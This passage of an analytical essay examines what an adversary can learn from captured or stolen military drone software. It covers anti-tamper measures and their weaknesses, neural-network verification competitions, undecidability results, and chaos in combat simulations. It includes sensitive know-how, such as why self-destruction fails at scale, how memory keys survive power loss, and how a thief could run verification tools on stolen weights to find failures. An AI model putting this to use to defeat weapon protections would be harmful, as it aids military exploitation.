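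Two earlier American losses show how little outsiders can usually tell about what a captor learned. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iranian officials later said they had decoded its data, and Iran built drones of the same shape. Anyone could copy the shape from photographs, so the lookalikes are no evidence about the software. In December 2016, a Chinese naval crew picked up a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea while an American ship was preparing to recover it. China returned it five days later. The Pentagon described it as commercial equipment gathering unclassified data, so there may have been little to lose. But five days is plenty of time to copy a disk, so the drone's return did not protect whatever was stored on it.

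### Capture compared with a break-in

A wreck contains only what one drone needed for one flight. The firm that wrote the software holds much more, which a spy can steal by hacking the firm's network or recruiting someone who works there.

| | From a captured drone | From a break-in at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Usually only the compiled program | Yes |
| Weights | The version on board | Current, older and perhaps unreleased versions |
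| Mission data | For the lost sortie | Little, since the military unit loads it |
| Training data and simulator | No | Yes |
| Seed | Only that drone's, if it is stored | Only if the developer sets it for every drone |

The owner's simulator is the most valuable entry in the table for prediction by simulation. Kuzyakin's engineers had to write their own virtual world for the Hornet, and any mistake in it carries over into their conclusions. A hacker who steals the owner's simulator gets one that still has faults, but that the owner has spent months comparing with real flights. An insider could also explain which parts of the software the developers do not trust.

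Capture can also alert the owner, who often knows a drone is missing, though not whether it burned, whereas a competent hacker may copy the code without leaving any sign.

Research on protecting weights has mostly dealt with theft from the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), describes 38 ways to steal the weights of a large commercial AI model, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and getting physical access to the machines. It defines five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to the weights.

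An army cannot follow the first piece of this advice for a drone's weights, because it sends thousands of copies of them towards the enemy. It can follow it for the simulator, the training data and the source code, none of which has to be on the drone. That partly supports the engineer in the online discussion, but the drone itself needs other protection.

### What anti-tamper measures can do

The US Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper* (2015) sets policy on measures to stop an enemy from developing countermeasures, copying the technology or altering the system. It covers exported weapons as well as those that American forces use. The measures are meant to deter, prevent, delay or react to an attempt, so a programme that gains only a delay still achieves one of the policy's aims. How useful a delay is depends on how soon the owner can change the software.

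Protecting the software also takes money and time that a weapons programme needs for other things. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that managers of American weapons programmes had trouble putting anti-tamper measures in place, partly because adding them late in development brought extra cost and delay. Those programmes were for aircraft and missiles worth millions of dollars, whereas a Hornet costs somewhere between $5,000 and $12,000, and a Molniya much less. A $500 protective module would barely change the price of a fighter jet, but it would add roughly 4% to 10% to the price of a Hornet and a larger share to that of a Molniya.

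**Encryption at rest** means storing files in scrambled form, so that nobody can read them without a key. It would have hidden the target list in Zaporizhzhia from anyone who had only the disk. It takes very little computing time. At 100 megabytes a second, a drone could decrypt a 10.7-megabyte detector like Scaleout's in about a tenth of a second. But the drone has to decrypt the network to use it, so it needs the key, and a captor who finds the key stored beside the files can read them too.

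Some processors solve part of this problem by holding the key in a protected area, where the chip can use it but no program can read it out. A drone built this way can start up without help from its crew, even on a captor's workbench. The captor then has black-box access, which is enough for the kind of rehearsal Kuzyakin described. His account of the simulated missions would fit a drone whose encryption nobody had broken.

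**Keys in volatile memory** deal with this more thoroughly. The crew loads the key shortly before launch, into memory that keeps its contents only while it has power. After a crash that cuts the power, the wreck contains scrambled files and no key, so the captor can neither read the network nor run it. The drawbacks are that someone has to distribute the keys safely and load one at every launch, and that a drone whose computer restarts in mid-air may be unable to reload its own software. A drone that lands softly with a working battery also still has the key in memory. Even after a crash cuts the power, the key may remain briefly, since Halderman and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, found that ordinary computer memory can hold readable data for seconds, and sometimes minutes, after losing power.

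**Secure boot** makes the computer check each program for the owner's digital signature and refuse to run any program without it. This stops an enemy who captures a drone from running its own program on the drone's computer to get at the protected files. It also makes it harder to plant altered software in a drone that the owner will use again. Secure boot alone does not hide the files, because an enemy can read an unencrypted disk without starting the drone. The owner has to guard the signing key as carefully as the weights, and crews lose some freedom to modify their drones in the field. The check can also be faulty. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch console and an early Jetson. Nvidia could not repair the units it had already sold, because the code was permanently built into the chip.

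**Self-destruction** is the oldest measure, and an attack drone already carries explosives. Knutov says that the Hornet's brittle foam body shatters when it falls and that the drone contains several detonators. He thinks this design is meant to protect its secrets as well as make it more destructive, though he doesn't know how Russia got an intact sample. Drones can also destroy their data without explosives, by erasing the keys or burning out the memory electrically. Both methods add parts that can fail or go off at the wrong moment, which endangers the drone's own crew if explosives are used.

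Self-destruction is also unlikely to protect the weights when an army loses many drones. Suppose it succeeds 99 times in 100, and an army loses 500 drones over enemy territory. On average, five will come down with their computers intact. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 500 destroy themselves is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The enemy needs only one intact drone to get the weights, because all 500 carry the same ones. The intact Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia were failures of this kind, since they should have blown up.

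Euromaidan Press, citing Forbes, reports that Ukrainian forces have also put malware in some of their drones, which makes a captured drone useless to Russian forces and can reveal its new operators' location. The malware should discourage people from plugging a captured drone straight into their own equipment or flying it again, but it poses much less risk to a laboratory that examines the disk on an isolated computer.

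**Keeping the computing off the vehicle** is the only one of these measures that leaves no network on the drone for a captor to find. The drone sends its camera images to a ground station, which runs the network and sends back steering commands. Russia's Lancet works partly this way, since a ground station picks the target. But the method fails as soon as somebody jams the link, which is the problem onboard networks are meant to solve. The transmissions may also give away the drone's position, and the ground station becomes a target for hackers and missiles.

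In practice an owner can keep some of the software and data off the drone. The software that plans a mission for a whole group of drones can stay at headquarters, because it finishes running before takeoff. The detector has to be on the drone, but it does not have to recognise every class of target that the army knows about. The drone can also carry map images of only one route, so that an enemy who captures it can't learn other routes from them.

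## Whether every behaviour can be enumerated or proved in advance

An army that loses hundreds of drones has to assume that at least one will reach an enemy laboratory in working order. An enemy with enough computers could then list everything the software will ever do, but only for a few controllers, which can be identified with simple arithmetic.

### Counting situations

Suppose a controller responds to six numerical inputs, such as the distance and direction of an obstacle, and ten values of each describe the situation well enough. That makes a million situations, and a laptop could run the controller in all of them almost instantly. But each additional input multiplies the total by ten.

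| Variables | Situations | Time at 10⁹ a second | Time at 10¹⁵ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10⁶ | a thousandth of a second | a billionth of a second |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years | 28 hours |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | about 32 trillion years | about 32 million years |

The faster computer does a million times as much work, and all this gains the enemy is six more variables.

A drone that steers by camera has many more than 30 inputs. A 640-by-640 colour image consists of 1.2 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has nearly three million digits. Even a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10¹²⁰ versions, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The count overstates the difficulty, because most of these pictures are noise that no camera would record, but nobody has a list of the ones a camera could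 record.

The other side's possible moves multiply in the same way. If a truck driver chooses each second whether to turn left, turn right or go straight on, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences in half a minute, and the faster computer can process them in a fifth of a second. A full minute allows about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences, which would take the same computer more than a million years.

An enemy can therefore tabulate a controller that has few inputs and stores little state. In Scaleout's drone, the PID controller and the scoring formula fit that description, but an engineer could understand both by reading them anyway. The enemy cannot tabulate the detector, or a whole flight against an opponent who keeps moving.

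### One proof for a whole region

Even a finished table has gaps. If it lists the controller's responses at 100 and 200 metres, the response at 150 metres might be different. A proof can cover every value in between and may take less work than the table.

One example is a toy network that measures how far a target is from the centre of an image. Its input x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Like many real networks, it is built from ReLU (rectified linear unit) nodes, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. One node computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum.

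Suppose somebody wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. There are infinitely many values of x, so they can't all be tested. A quick estimate goes through the network once and tracks only the lowest and highest possible values. Each node outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the claim. Splitting the problem at zero gives a tighter limit. If x is zero or more, the second node outputs 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node outputs 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every possible input, so the claim is proved.

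Larger networks work the same way. For any fixed combination of nodes that are on (passing a number through) and off (giving zero), the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which standard software can check quickly. The network thus divides its space of inputs into pieces, with a different formula on each. But a network with n ReLU nodes has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes, which is too many to check one by one. Many combinations never occur (in the toy network, both nodes cannot be on at once), and good software rules out most of the others by estimating bounds before it splits the problem into cases. How many it can rule out depends on the network.

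### Logic puzzles inside networks

No known method avoids the splitting in every case, and there is good reason to think that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets a given condition. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed input, but a method that always found such an input quickly, or quickly showed that there was none, would prove that P = NP.

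Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the solver has to make every clause true at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU node can then check a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value of y is 0 if all three parts of a clause are false and exactly 1 if any of them is true. The network's output is the sum of these values over all the clauses, so in a puzzle with 50 clauses, an input that produces 50 is a solution. The construction must also prevent inputs from taking values such as one half. Two other researchers later repaired some details of the proof, as Schilling and Zimmermann note, but the result still holds.

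Some networks are very hard to analyse. A network trained to fly a drone may or may not be one of them.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. It isn't a weapon, but a drone dodging an interceptor would need much the same information. ACAS Xu began as the kind of table the enemy would like to have, listing the best advice for each situation. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. The developers then trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together took up less than 3 megabytes.

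Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five options: carry on, turn left or right weakly (1.5 degrees a second), or turn left or right strongly (3 degrees a second). The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network is used.

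Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. However many encounters there are, they cannot exclude a fault at a point that nobody tried, so Katz and colleagues set out to prove general statements:

| Statement | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is near and comes from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
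| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never to carry on (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for carrying on stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| After a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation, the advice is to carry on or keep turning weakly left | False, with an example | 11 hours |
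| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer | |

The first of these would be very useful to an enemy. Anyone approaching from the left could be certain that the network would advise a hard right turn at every distance, angle and speed within the stated limits, and could put a second interceptor on the right. The false statement is useful too, because the example is a situation in which the network departs from the table it was meant to copy.

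The computing time for a proof also grew more slowly than the number of situations it covered. In another test, Katz and colleagues took one situation and checked whether the advice stayed the same when all five inputs varied slightly. The proof took 6 seconds for variations of up to 0.01 (in the network's own units) and about four hours for variations of up to 0.1. That is about 2,400 times as long for a region of inputs with 100,000 times the volume.

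Verification software has improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report by the organisers of a yearly contest for such programs, says that three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within 116 seconds each. These included the questions Katz and colleagues had left open. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them.

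### From one decision to a whole flight

Each ACAS Xu proof concerns a single piece of advice, but a flight involves thousands of decisions, each made in a situation that earlier ones helped create. Reachability analysis computes which situations a controlled system can and cannot get into from given starting points, for example whether a drone launched from a certain field can ever reach a certain bridge.

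Schilling and Zimmermann proved that this problem is undecidable for networks in a control loop, which means that no program can answer every such question correctly, however long it runs and however fast the computer. The result holds even without any physics, since the world in their system only stores the network's output and feeds it back as the next input. The problem is already undecidable for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, run from a single starting point.

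The proof shows that such a network can carry out any program for a very simple computer, the two-counter machine. This machine keeps two whole numbers and the number of the program line it has reached. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Here is a program for it:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Line 1: if the second counter is zero, go to line 0.
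- Line 2: stop.

The machine's successive states, written as the line number followed by the two counters, are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. The second counter stays at zero, so the machine never gets to line 2. That is easy to see here, but mathematicians have known for decades that no general method can determine, for every program, whether a two-counter machine will stop.

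Schilling and Zimmermann's network takes those three numbers and outputs the next three. It has a group of nodes for each line of the program. For each line, a small circuit of ReLU nodes outputs 1 if the machine is on that line and 0 otherwise, which switches on the right group. That group carries out its instruction while the others pass the numbers through unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies. Each cycle of the control loop performs one step of the program, so the system reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program stops. No method can determine whether every program stops, so no method can settle every reachability question.

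The undecidability result protects a real drone less than it seems to, because the proof needs counters that can grow without limit, and a drone's computer has a fixed amount of memory. More importantly, the drone's battery limits how many steps it can take. The enemy wants to know whether the drone can reach the bridge within, say, 20 minutes, and a question about a fixed number of steps is decidable, at least if the model of the surroundings is simple enough. The enemy can run the loop that many times from one starting point and check whether the drone reaches the bridge. It can also run the loop on a whole region of starting points at once, because a ReLU network turns a region with flat sides into a finite number of such regions, which become the starting regions for the next step.

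The amount of computation is still a problem. If every step cuts each region in two, 50 steps can produce about 10¹⁵ pieces, and the steering loop in Scaleout's drone goes through 50 steps in less than two seconds. Many programs therefore enclose the pieces in one simpler region that is slightly too large. This keeps the computation manageable, but the excess can grow with each step until the region covers the bridge even though the drone could never get there. The enemy then cannot tell from the result whether the drone could reach the bridge.

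Some proofs can show where a drone will end up without tracing its flight. Let x be the drone's distance from the point it is steering towards. Suppose a quantity V, which depends on the drone's state, is never negative and falls by at least x² at every step. Because V starts at a finite value, the x² terms cannot add up to more than that value, so the distance must shrink towards zero. If a controller halves the distance at each step, for example, V = 2x² works, because it falls from 2x² to 0.5x². Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. It makes a condition on a single step enough to prove that the drone approaches its target over unlimited time.

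*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) gives a way to search for these functions by computer, with examples of up to 50 state variables and networks of several hundred nodes. It also proves that whether a system controlled by a ReLU network always settles at its target is undecidable in general, even when the rest of the system is linear. The two results are compatible because the search can fail, and a failure doesn't show whether the system is unstable or the search was too limited. If the search succeeds, an enemy would know where the drone ends up from every starting point, but not the route it takes.

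### What current programs can prove

The competition that included the ACAS Xu networks has grown quickly. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part that year, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 programs and 24 sets, containing 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, either by proving the statement or by producing an input that broke it. The sets differ widely:

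| Network | What each question covers | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 weights | Ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks, 1,000 to 4,000 weights | Every state within set limits, for 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| Camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft, 203,000 weights | Ranges of four variables that generate the image | 60 of 60 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
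| Reduced YOLO object detector | Small changes to one image | 66 of 72 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, about 1 to 2 million weights | Changes of various sizes to one image | 36 of 45 |

The size of the network matters less than one might expect. VGGNet-16 has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN still resolved every query about it. But each query concerned only one photograph and small changes to its pixels. A proof that a detector will recognise a truck in one photograph, even if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, does not help the enemy predict whether it will recognise the truck in a photograph taken from the other side. The safety certificates come much closer to predicting behaviour because they cover every state within their limits, but they involve at most six variables.

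The competition's version of YOLO, the family that Scaleout's detector comes from, is much smaller than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. An image of 640 by 640 has about 150 times as many pixels. Each question is whether the detector would still find the same object after any small change to the image.

For the taxiing aircraft, the developers avoided having to check every possible image by training a second network to generate the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined this network to the controller, making a system with four inputs and no camera. Nine programs answered all 60 questions about it. An enemy could do the same with a stolen detector, but the proofs would apply only to images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

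Most of the questions concern one pass through a network. The safety certificates also take the system's motion into account, to check whether a system that starts inside a safe region always stays there. Another set similarly covers the stability of a simplified quadcopter that moves in two dimensions. Two programs answered all 80 questions in that set, and no other program answered more than 9. The quadcopter's physics was represented by a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so any error in that network would carry over into the proof. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate, much smaller competition devoted to networks that control moving systems, which had five programs and 12 problems in 2025.

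An enemy should not expect the same 94 per cent success rate on its own questions, because the proposers chose the problems to fit a limit on running time, normally six hours for a whole set. Some proposers also removed questions that were too easy, and others removed networks' obvious failures. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 questions that one proposer picked to include very hard cases.

The programs also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. One set of 60 questions tests for such mistakes with planted failures that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, but PyRAT, which came third overall, found only 7. An author can also use cryptography to give a program responses that no feasible test reveals, by tying them to a secret input that nobody can work out from the code.

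An enemy would not have to develop this software, because the code of α,β-CROWN is public. A team of two built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it answered 3,108 questions. The enemy would still need a good model of the drone's surroundings.

### Hard in general, easy in many cases

People who think that a copy of the software reveals little about how it will behave in battle are right that nobody can list everything a camera-guided drone might do. NP-hardness and undecidability support their view much less, because they mean only that no method works quickly, or at all, on every network. In the 2026 competition, four programs solved every problem in a set of 100 random logic puzzles turned into networks, much as in Katz and colleagues' proof. The puzzles had at most 100 variables, and the same programs may well fail on larger ones,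 but an owner who relies on hardness needs a reason to think that its own network is a hard case.

An owner who fears that an enemy will obtain a network's weights might try to make the network harder to analyse. A program called ReluSplitter does this by rewriting the network so that more of its nodes can be either on or off, while its outputs stay exactly the same. The competition allowed three times the usual time for these rewritten networks, and two programs still answered every question about them.

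Those who see the copy as equivalent to the force lose little by giving up on listing every behaviour, because random samples do not have to cover the state space. A pollster needs about the same number of interviews in a large country as in a small one. If an enemy runs six million rehearsals, drawn at random from the battles it expects, and the drones turn back in none of them, it can be 95 per cent confident that they would turn back in fewer than one such battle in two million. The number of possible situations does not affect this calculation, but the result holds only for the kinds of battle that the enemy expects.

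The competition offers some support to those who think that one weakness is enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program included as a yardstick, found 85 per cent as many failures as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. One large set of questions about classifying sentences accounts for much of the first figure, but without that set the figures are still 66 and 24 per cent. Finding an input that breaks a network thus took much less sophistication than proving that none exists. In the traffic-sign set, all 36 answers were failures, and no program proved any network safe around any image.

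Owners who would tolerate a leak can run the same software before a thief does. They can also train a network in a way that makes proofs easier. One image classifier trained this way classified 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly, and for 66 per cent of the pictures α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to 2 steps in 255 to each colour value would alter the correct answer. A thief with the weights can run the same proofs, skip the pictures proved safe against such changes and attack the rest.

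## How well simulating a copy forecasts a battle

Even the strongest proofs about a learned controller hold only for modelled environments. An enemy who wants to simulate whole battles needs a much fuller model, and a perfect copy of the software is only part of it.

### What the copy leaves out

Suppose an enemy wants to know which of two trucks a drone will attack at noon tomorrow. The drone's program computes commands from inputs, so the enemy has to give the copy every input that could affect the choice.

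| Missing input | How it can change the attack | What the enemy can learn beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and mission data | A different target has priority | Yesterday's settings, from a wreck |
| Sensor noise | Glare hides a truck for a few frames | The usual amount, by testing a captured camera |
| Weather and light | A gust or shadow changes the approach | A forecast, and measurements at its own positions |
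| Damage | A chipped propeller makes the drone pull to one side | Almost nothing |
| Lost messages | Two drones attack the same truck | How often jamming works, but not which message it will block |
| Human decisions | A driver brakes, or an operator calls off the attack | Its own side's plans |
| Seed | The drone dodges left instead of right | Only what an intact drone has stored |

Orders can greatly affect how well a simulation forecasts a battle. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how American warships prepare Aegis, their air-defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and writes a set of behaviour "packages" for the automatic modes, and the captain decides which to activate. An enemy with the complete Aegis program would still not know which packages a ship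 had on board for a given deployment.

The computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. As *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts, he argued that the programmers would have to make assumptions about targets and decoys that the other side could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically before then. He was warning the software's owner, but anyone who simulates a stolen copy has to make the same kind of assumptions. The enemy does have one advantage, because it knows the missing inputs that depend on its own actions, such as where its trucks will be and whether it will lay smoke.

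### How small errors grow

Missing inputs matter more in systems where small errors grow, a property mathematicians call sensitive dependence on initial conditions. For example, a pencil balanced on its point falls faster the further it leans, so a lean too slight to see soon becomes a large one.

Take a chase in which any error in the drone's predicted position doubles every 2 seconds:

error after t seconds = starting error × 2^(t/2)

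If the enemy knows the drone's starting position to within 1 centimetre, the forecast error doubles every 2 seconds and reaches about 10 metres after 20 seconds, which is enough for the forecast to put the drone on the wrong side of a building. If the enemy measures the position a thousand times more precisely, to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the error still reaches about 10 metres after 40 seconds. To forecast a ten-minute attack this way, the enemy would have to know the starting position to within far less than the width of an atom.

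The doubling time in this example is invented, and a real drone's would change from moment to moment. But even a simple formula can be extremely sensitive to its starting value. Vinyard (2001) demonstrates this in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* with a formula that repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.7, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. If the starting number changes by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the new sequence looks the same as the original for about 40 steps and then no longer resembles it.

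### A battle that turns on ten soldiers

Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, found the same sensitivity in a simulated battle. Their study for RAND used a model with no terrain, no weather and no chance. A large Red force fights a smaller but more effective Blue one, and both follow fixed rules, which Vinyard lists:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per step | Red's strength ÷ 2,048 | Blue's strength ÷ 512 |
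| Calls for reinforcements if | Red has at least 4 times Blue's numbers, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | Red has at most 2.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Reinforcements | Up to 5 groups of 300, each arriving after 70 steps | The same |
| Withdraws if | Red has at least 10 times Blue's numbers, or Blue is below 70% | Red has at most 1.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red is below 70% |

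Anyone simulating this battle is in the position of an enemy with a perfect copy of the software and a perfect simulator. When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, a larger Red force does at least as well as a smaller one, as one would expect. Red loses if it starts with fewer than about 2,800 soldiers and wins with more. But when Blue starts with 450, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's starting force increases from 700 to 1,800. Analysts call such a result non-monotonic, meaning a side can do worse after gaining strength.

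The reinforcement rule helps to explain this. Red calls for reinforcements when the ratio of its soldiers to Blue's is below a limit. If 1,120 Red soldiers face 450 Blue, the ratio is 2.49, so Red calls at once and 300 more soldiers arrive 70 steps later. With 1,130, the ratio is 2.51, just over the limit, so Red does not call and misses the early reinforcements. Blue then loses a larger share of its force at each step than Red does, so the ratio rises further above the limit.

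Dewar and colleagues linked the reversals to mathematical chaos, caused by making reinforcement depend on the state of the battle, and showed that larger models could behave this way too. Their paper started a long argument among military analysts. According to Vinyard, a critic named Cooper made the reversals disappear by having each side count its reserves before deciding to withdraw, as a real commander surely would. Others proposed choosing the thresholds at random, but two of the original RAND researchers presented a case in which that made the reversals worse. Vinyard later varied nine pairs of the model's settings and found reversals in 78 of 144 maps of the results, so they were not limited to one pair. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) shows that chaos can also arise in another model, in which the defender withdraws by rule.

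Cooper's change is a good reason not to infer from this simulated battle that real battles are chaotic, and Dewar and colleagues gave the same warning. The result does show that knowing both sides' rules is not enough to forecast who wins. An enemy can test a forecast by rerunning the simulation with slightly different starting numbers. If the winner stays the same, as with 900 Blue soldiers, the forecast can be right despite some bad intelligence. If the winner keeps changing, the enemy should not rely on any single run.

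### The same program on two computers

A second computer can introduce errors even with the right program and inputs. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In the usual format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A neural network adds up millions of products, and different chips and software libraries split up that work differently. An enemy can avoid most of these errors by buying the same chip and running the same compiled program, provided the program always adds in the same order.

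Palmore, a mathematician who studied the RAND model, named chaos in computation as one cause of instability in combat simulations. Vinyard measured the effect by running a version of the model without withdrawals, first with the usual 17 digits and then with more. After 3,278 steps, the ratios of Red to Blue in the two runs differed by more than 1, enough to change which side called for reinforcements. Each extra digit delayed this difference by about 224 steps. The original RAND model ran for 200,000 steps, so following one of its battles exactly would take about 900 digits.

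Sensibly designed drone software should be less sensitive than that, and a difference in the sixteenth digit matters only when two options are almost tied. Timing causes larger differences. Scaleout's detector needs about 30 of the 33 milliseconds between camera frames, so if the chip gets hot and slows down a little, the detector can miss a frame. The steering program then has to use an older position, even though the drone has since moved more than half a metre.

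Identical programs in a group also diverge when they receive different messages, as the critic in the online discussion pointed out. Suppose drone A finds a truck and tells the others that it will attack. Drone B receives the message and looks for another target. Jamming blocks the message to drone C, so C attacks the same truck. B and C now have different records of the battle, and any later decision that uses those records may differ. The enemy could simulate this exactly only if it knew which messages would get through.

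### Forecasting frequencies

An enemy can use the copy to estimate how often its convoy would get through, even if it can't predict the outcome of a particular battle. It simulates the battle 10,000 times, drawing the wind, light, lost messages and starting positions at random each time, and counts how often the convoy gets through.

The standard error, which measures how far such a count is likely to be off by chance, is

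√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of runs. It is largest when p is one half, and with 10,000 runs it comes to 0.005, or half a percentage point. If the convoy gets through in 62 per cent of the runs, the long-run figure in that simulator is therefore almost certainly between 61 and 63 per cent. No single run has to be right for this to work.

Vinyard's results show that the probability of winning can follow a smooth pattern even when the outcomes of single battles do not. When the rates at which soldiers kill each other varied at random, and each starting position was simulated 1,000 times, the patchwork of Red and Blue victories became smooth bands of probability. Randomising those rates cut the reversals by an average factor of 10,000, but randomising other settings sometimes increased them, by as much as a hundredfold. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of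 Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had already shown that results depend on where randomness is added and how much. An enemy therefore has to measure how much the wind and the detector actually vary, and cannot simply add noise until the results look smooth.

Rounding errors affect forecasts of frequencies less than forecasts of single battles. In Vinyard's comparison, the two runs stopped matching at each moment but kept passing through nearly the same combinations of Red and Blue strength. Vinyard explains this by the shadowing lemma, a theorem under which a computed path stays close to an exact path from a slightly different start. The standard theorem covers only certain smooth systems, and this model jumps whenever reinforcements arrive, so the comparison itself is better evidence than the theorem. The theorem also relates only the computed and exact versions of the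 same model, so it cannot correct for a model that misrepresents the world.

Running the simulation more times does not correct errors in the simulator. If the enemy's simulator renders trucks less sharply than the real camera records them, the copy will miss too many. The simulated convoy might then get through 62 per cent of the time, when the real one would get through 45 per cent. A million runs would reduce the standard error to a twentieth of a percentage point, but the estimate would still be about 62 per cent. Errors of this kind are easy to make. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports a warning, from a study by a United Nations research institute, that battlefield data will always vary more than the sample designers use for training and testing. In one company's demonstration, targeting software marked a tree and a person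 walking through a car park as identical targets.

An enemy might only want to know whether smoke works better than netting. A simulation error that affects both equally would not change the answer. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the RAND study, reports that many military modellers defend their simulations this way, but argues that comparisons are safe only if extra strength never makes the result worse. Averaging over many varied runs answers much of that objection. But smoke and netting affect a camera differently, so a simulator that gets haze wrong could still rank them in the wrong order.

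Feedback control also makes forecasting easier, because a controller that keeps measuring and correcting its error makes paths from different starting points converge. If it removes half of the error at every step, two drones that start 4 metres apart on their way to the same point are less than a centimetre apart after nine steps. If gusts that the enemy failed to predict add at most 10 centimetres of error at each step, they never account for more than 20 centimetres of difference between the simulated drone and the real one. So a rough simulator may be enough while a drone is closing in on one truck. When the drone has to choose between two trucks, a few centimetres can again decide where it goes.

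### What flight tests had to correct

The simulation gap is the difference between how software behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. Developers who train controllers in simulation have to close this gap before their aircraft will fly properly, so their test flights are the best evidence of its size.

The US Air Force's X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter that software can fly, with safety pilots on board to take over. In December 2022, programs that had previously fought only in simulation flew it, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The Aviationist (2026) reported that the aircraft made 12 flights that month, all against simulated opponents. The ACE programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said there were no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. DefenseScoop reported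 that DARPA did not disclose the differences.

The following year, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Some of those changes were probably improvements or safety features, so the number does not measure the simulator's errors, but it suggests how much an owner can learn by flying. The head of the Test Pilot School told Defense One (2024) that engineers loaded changes while the aircraft was waiting to take off and switched between versions of a program in the air. An enemy with a week-old copy might therefore be simulating a program the aircraft no longer uses.

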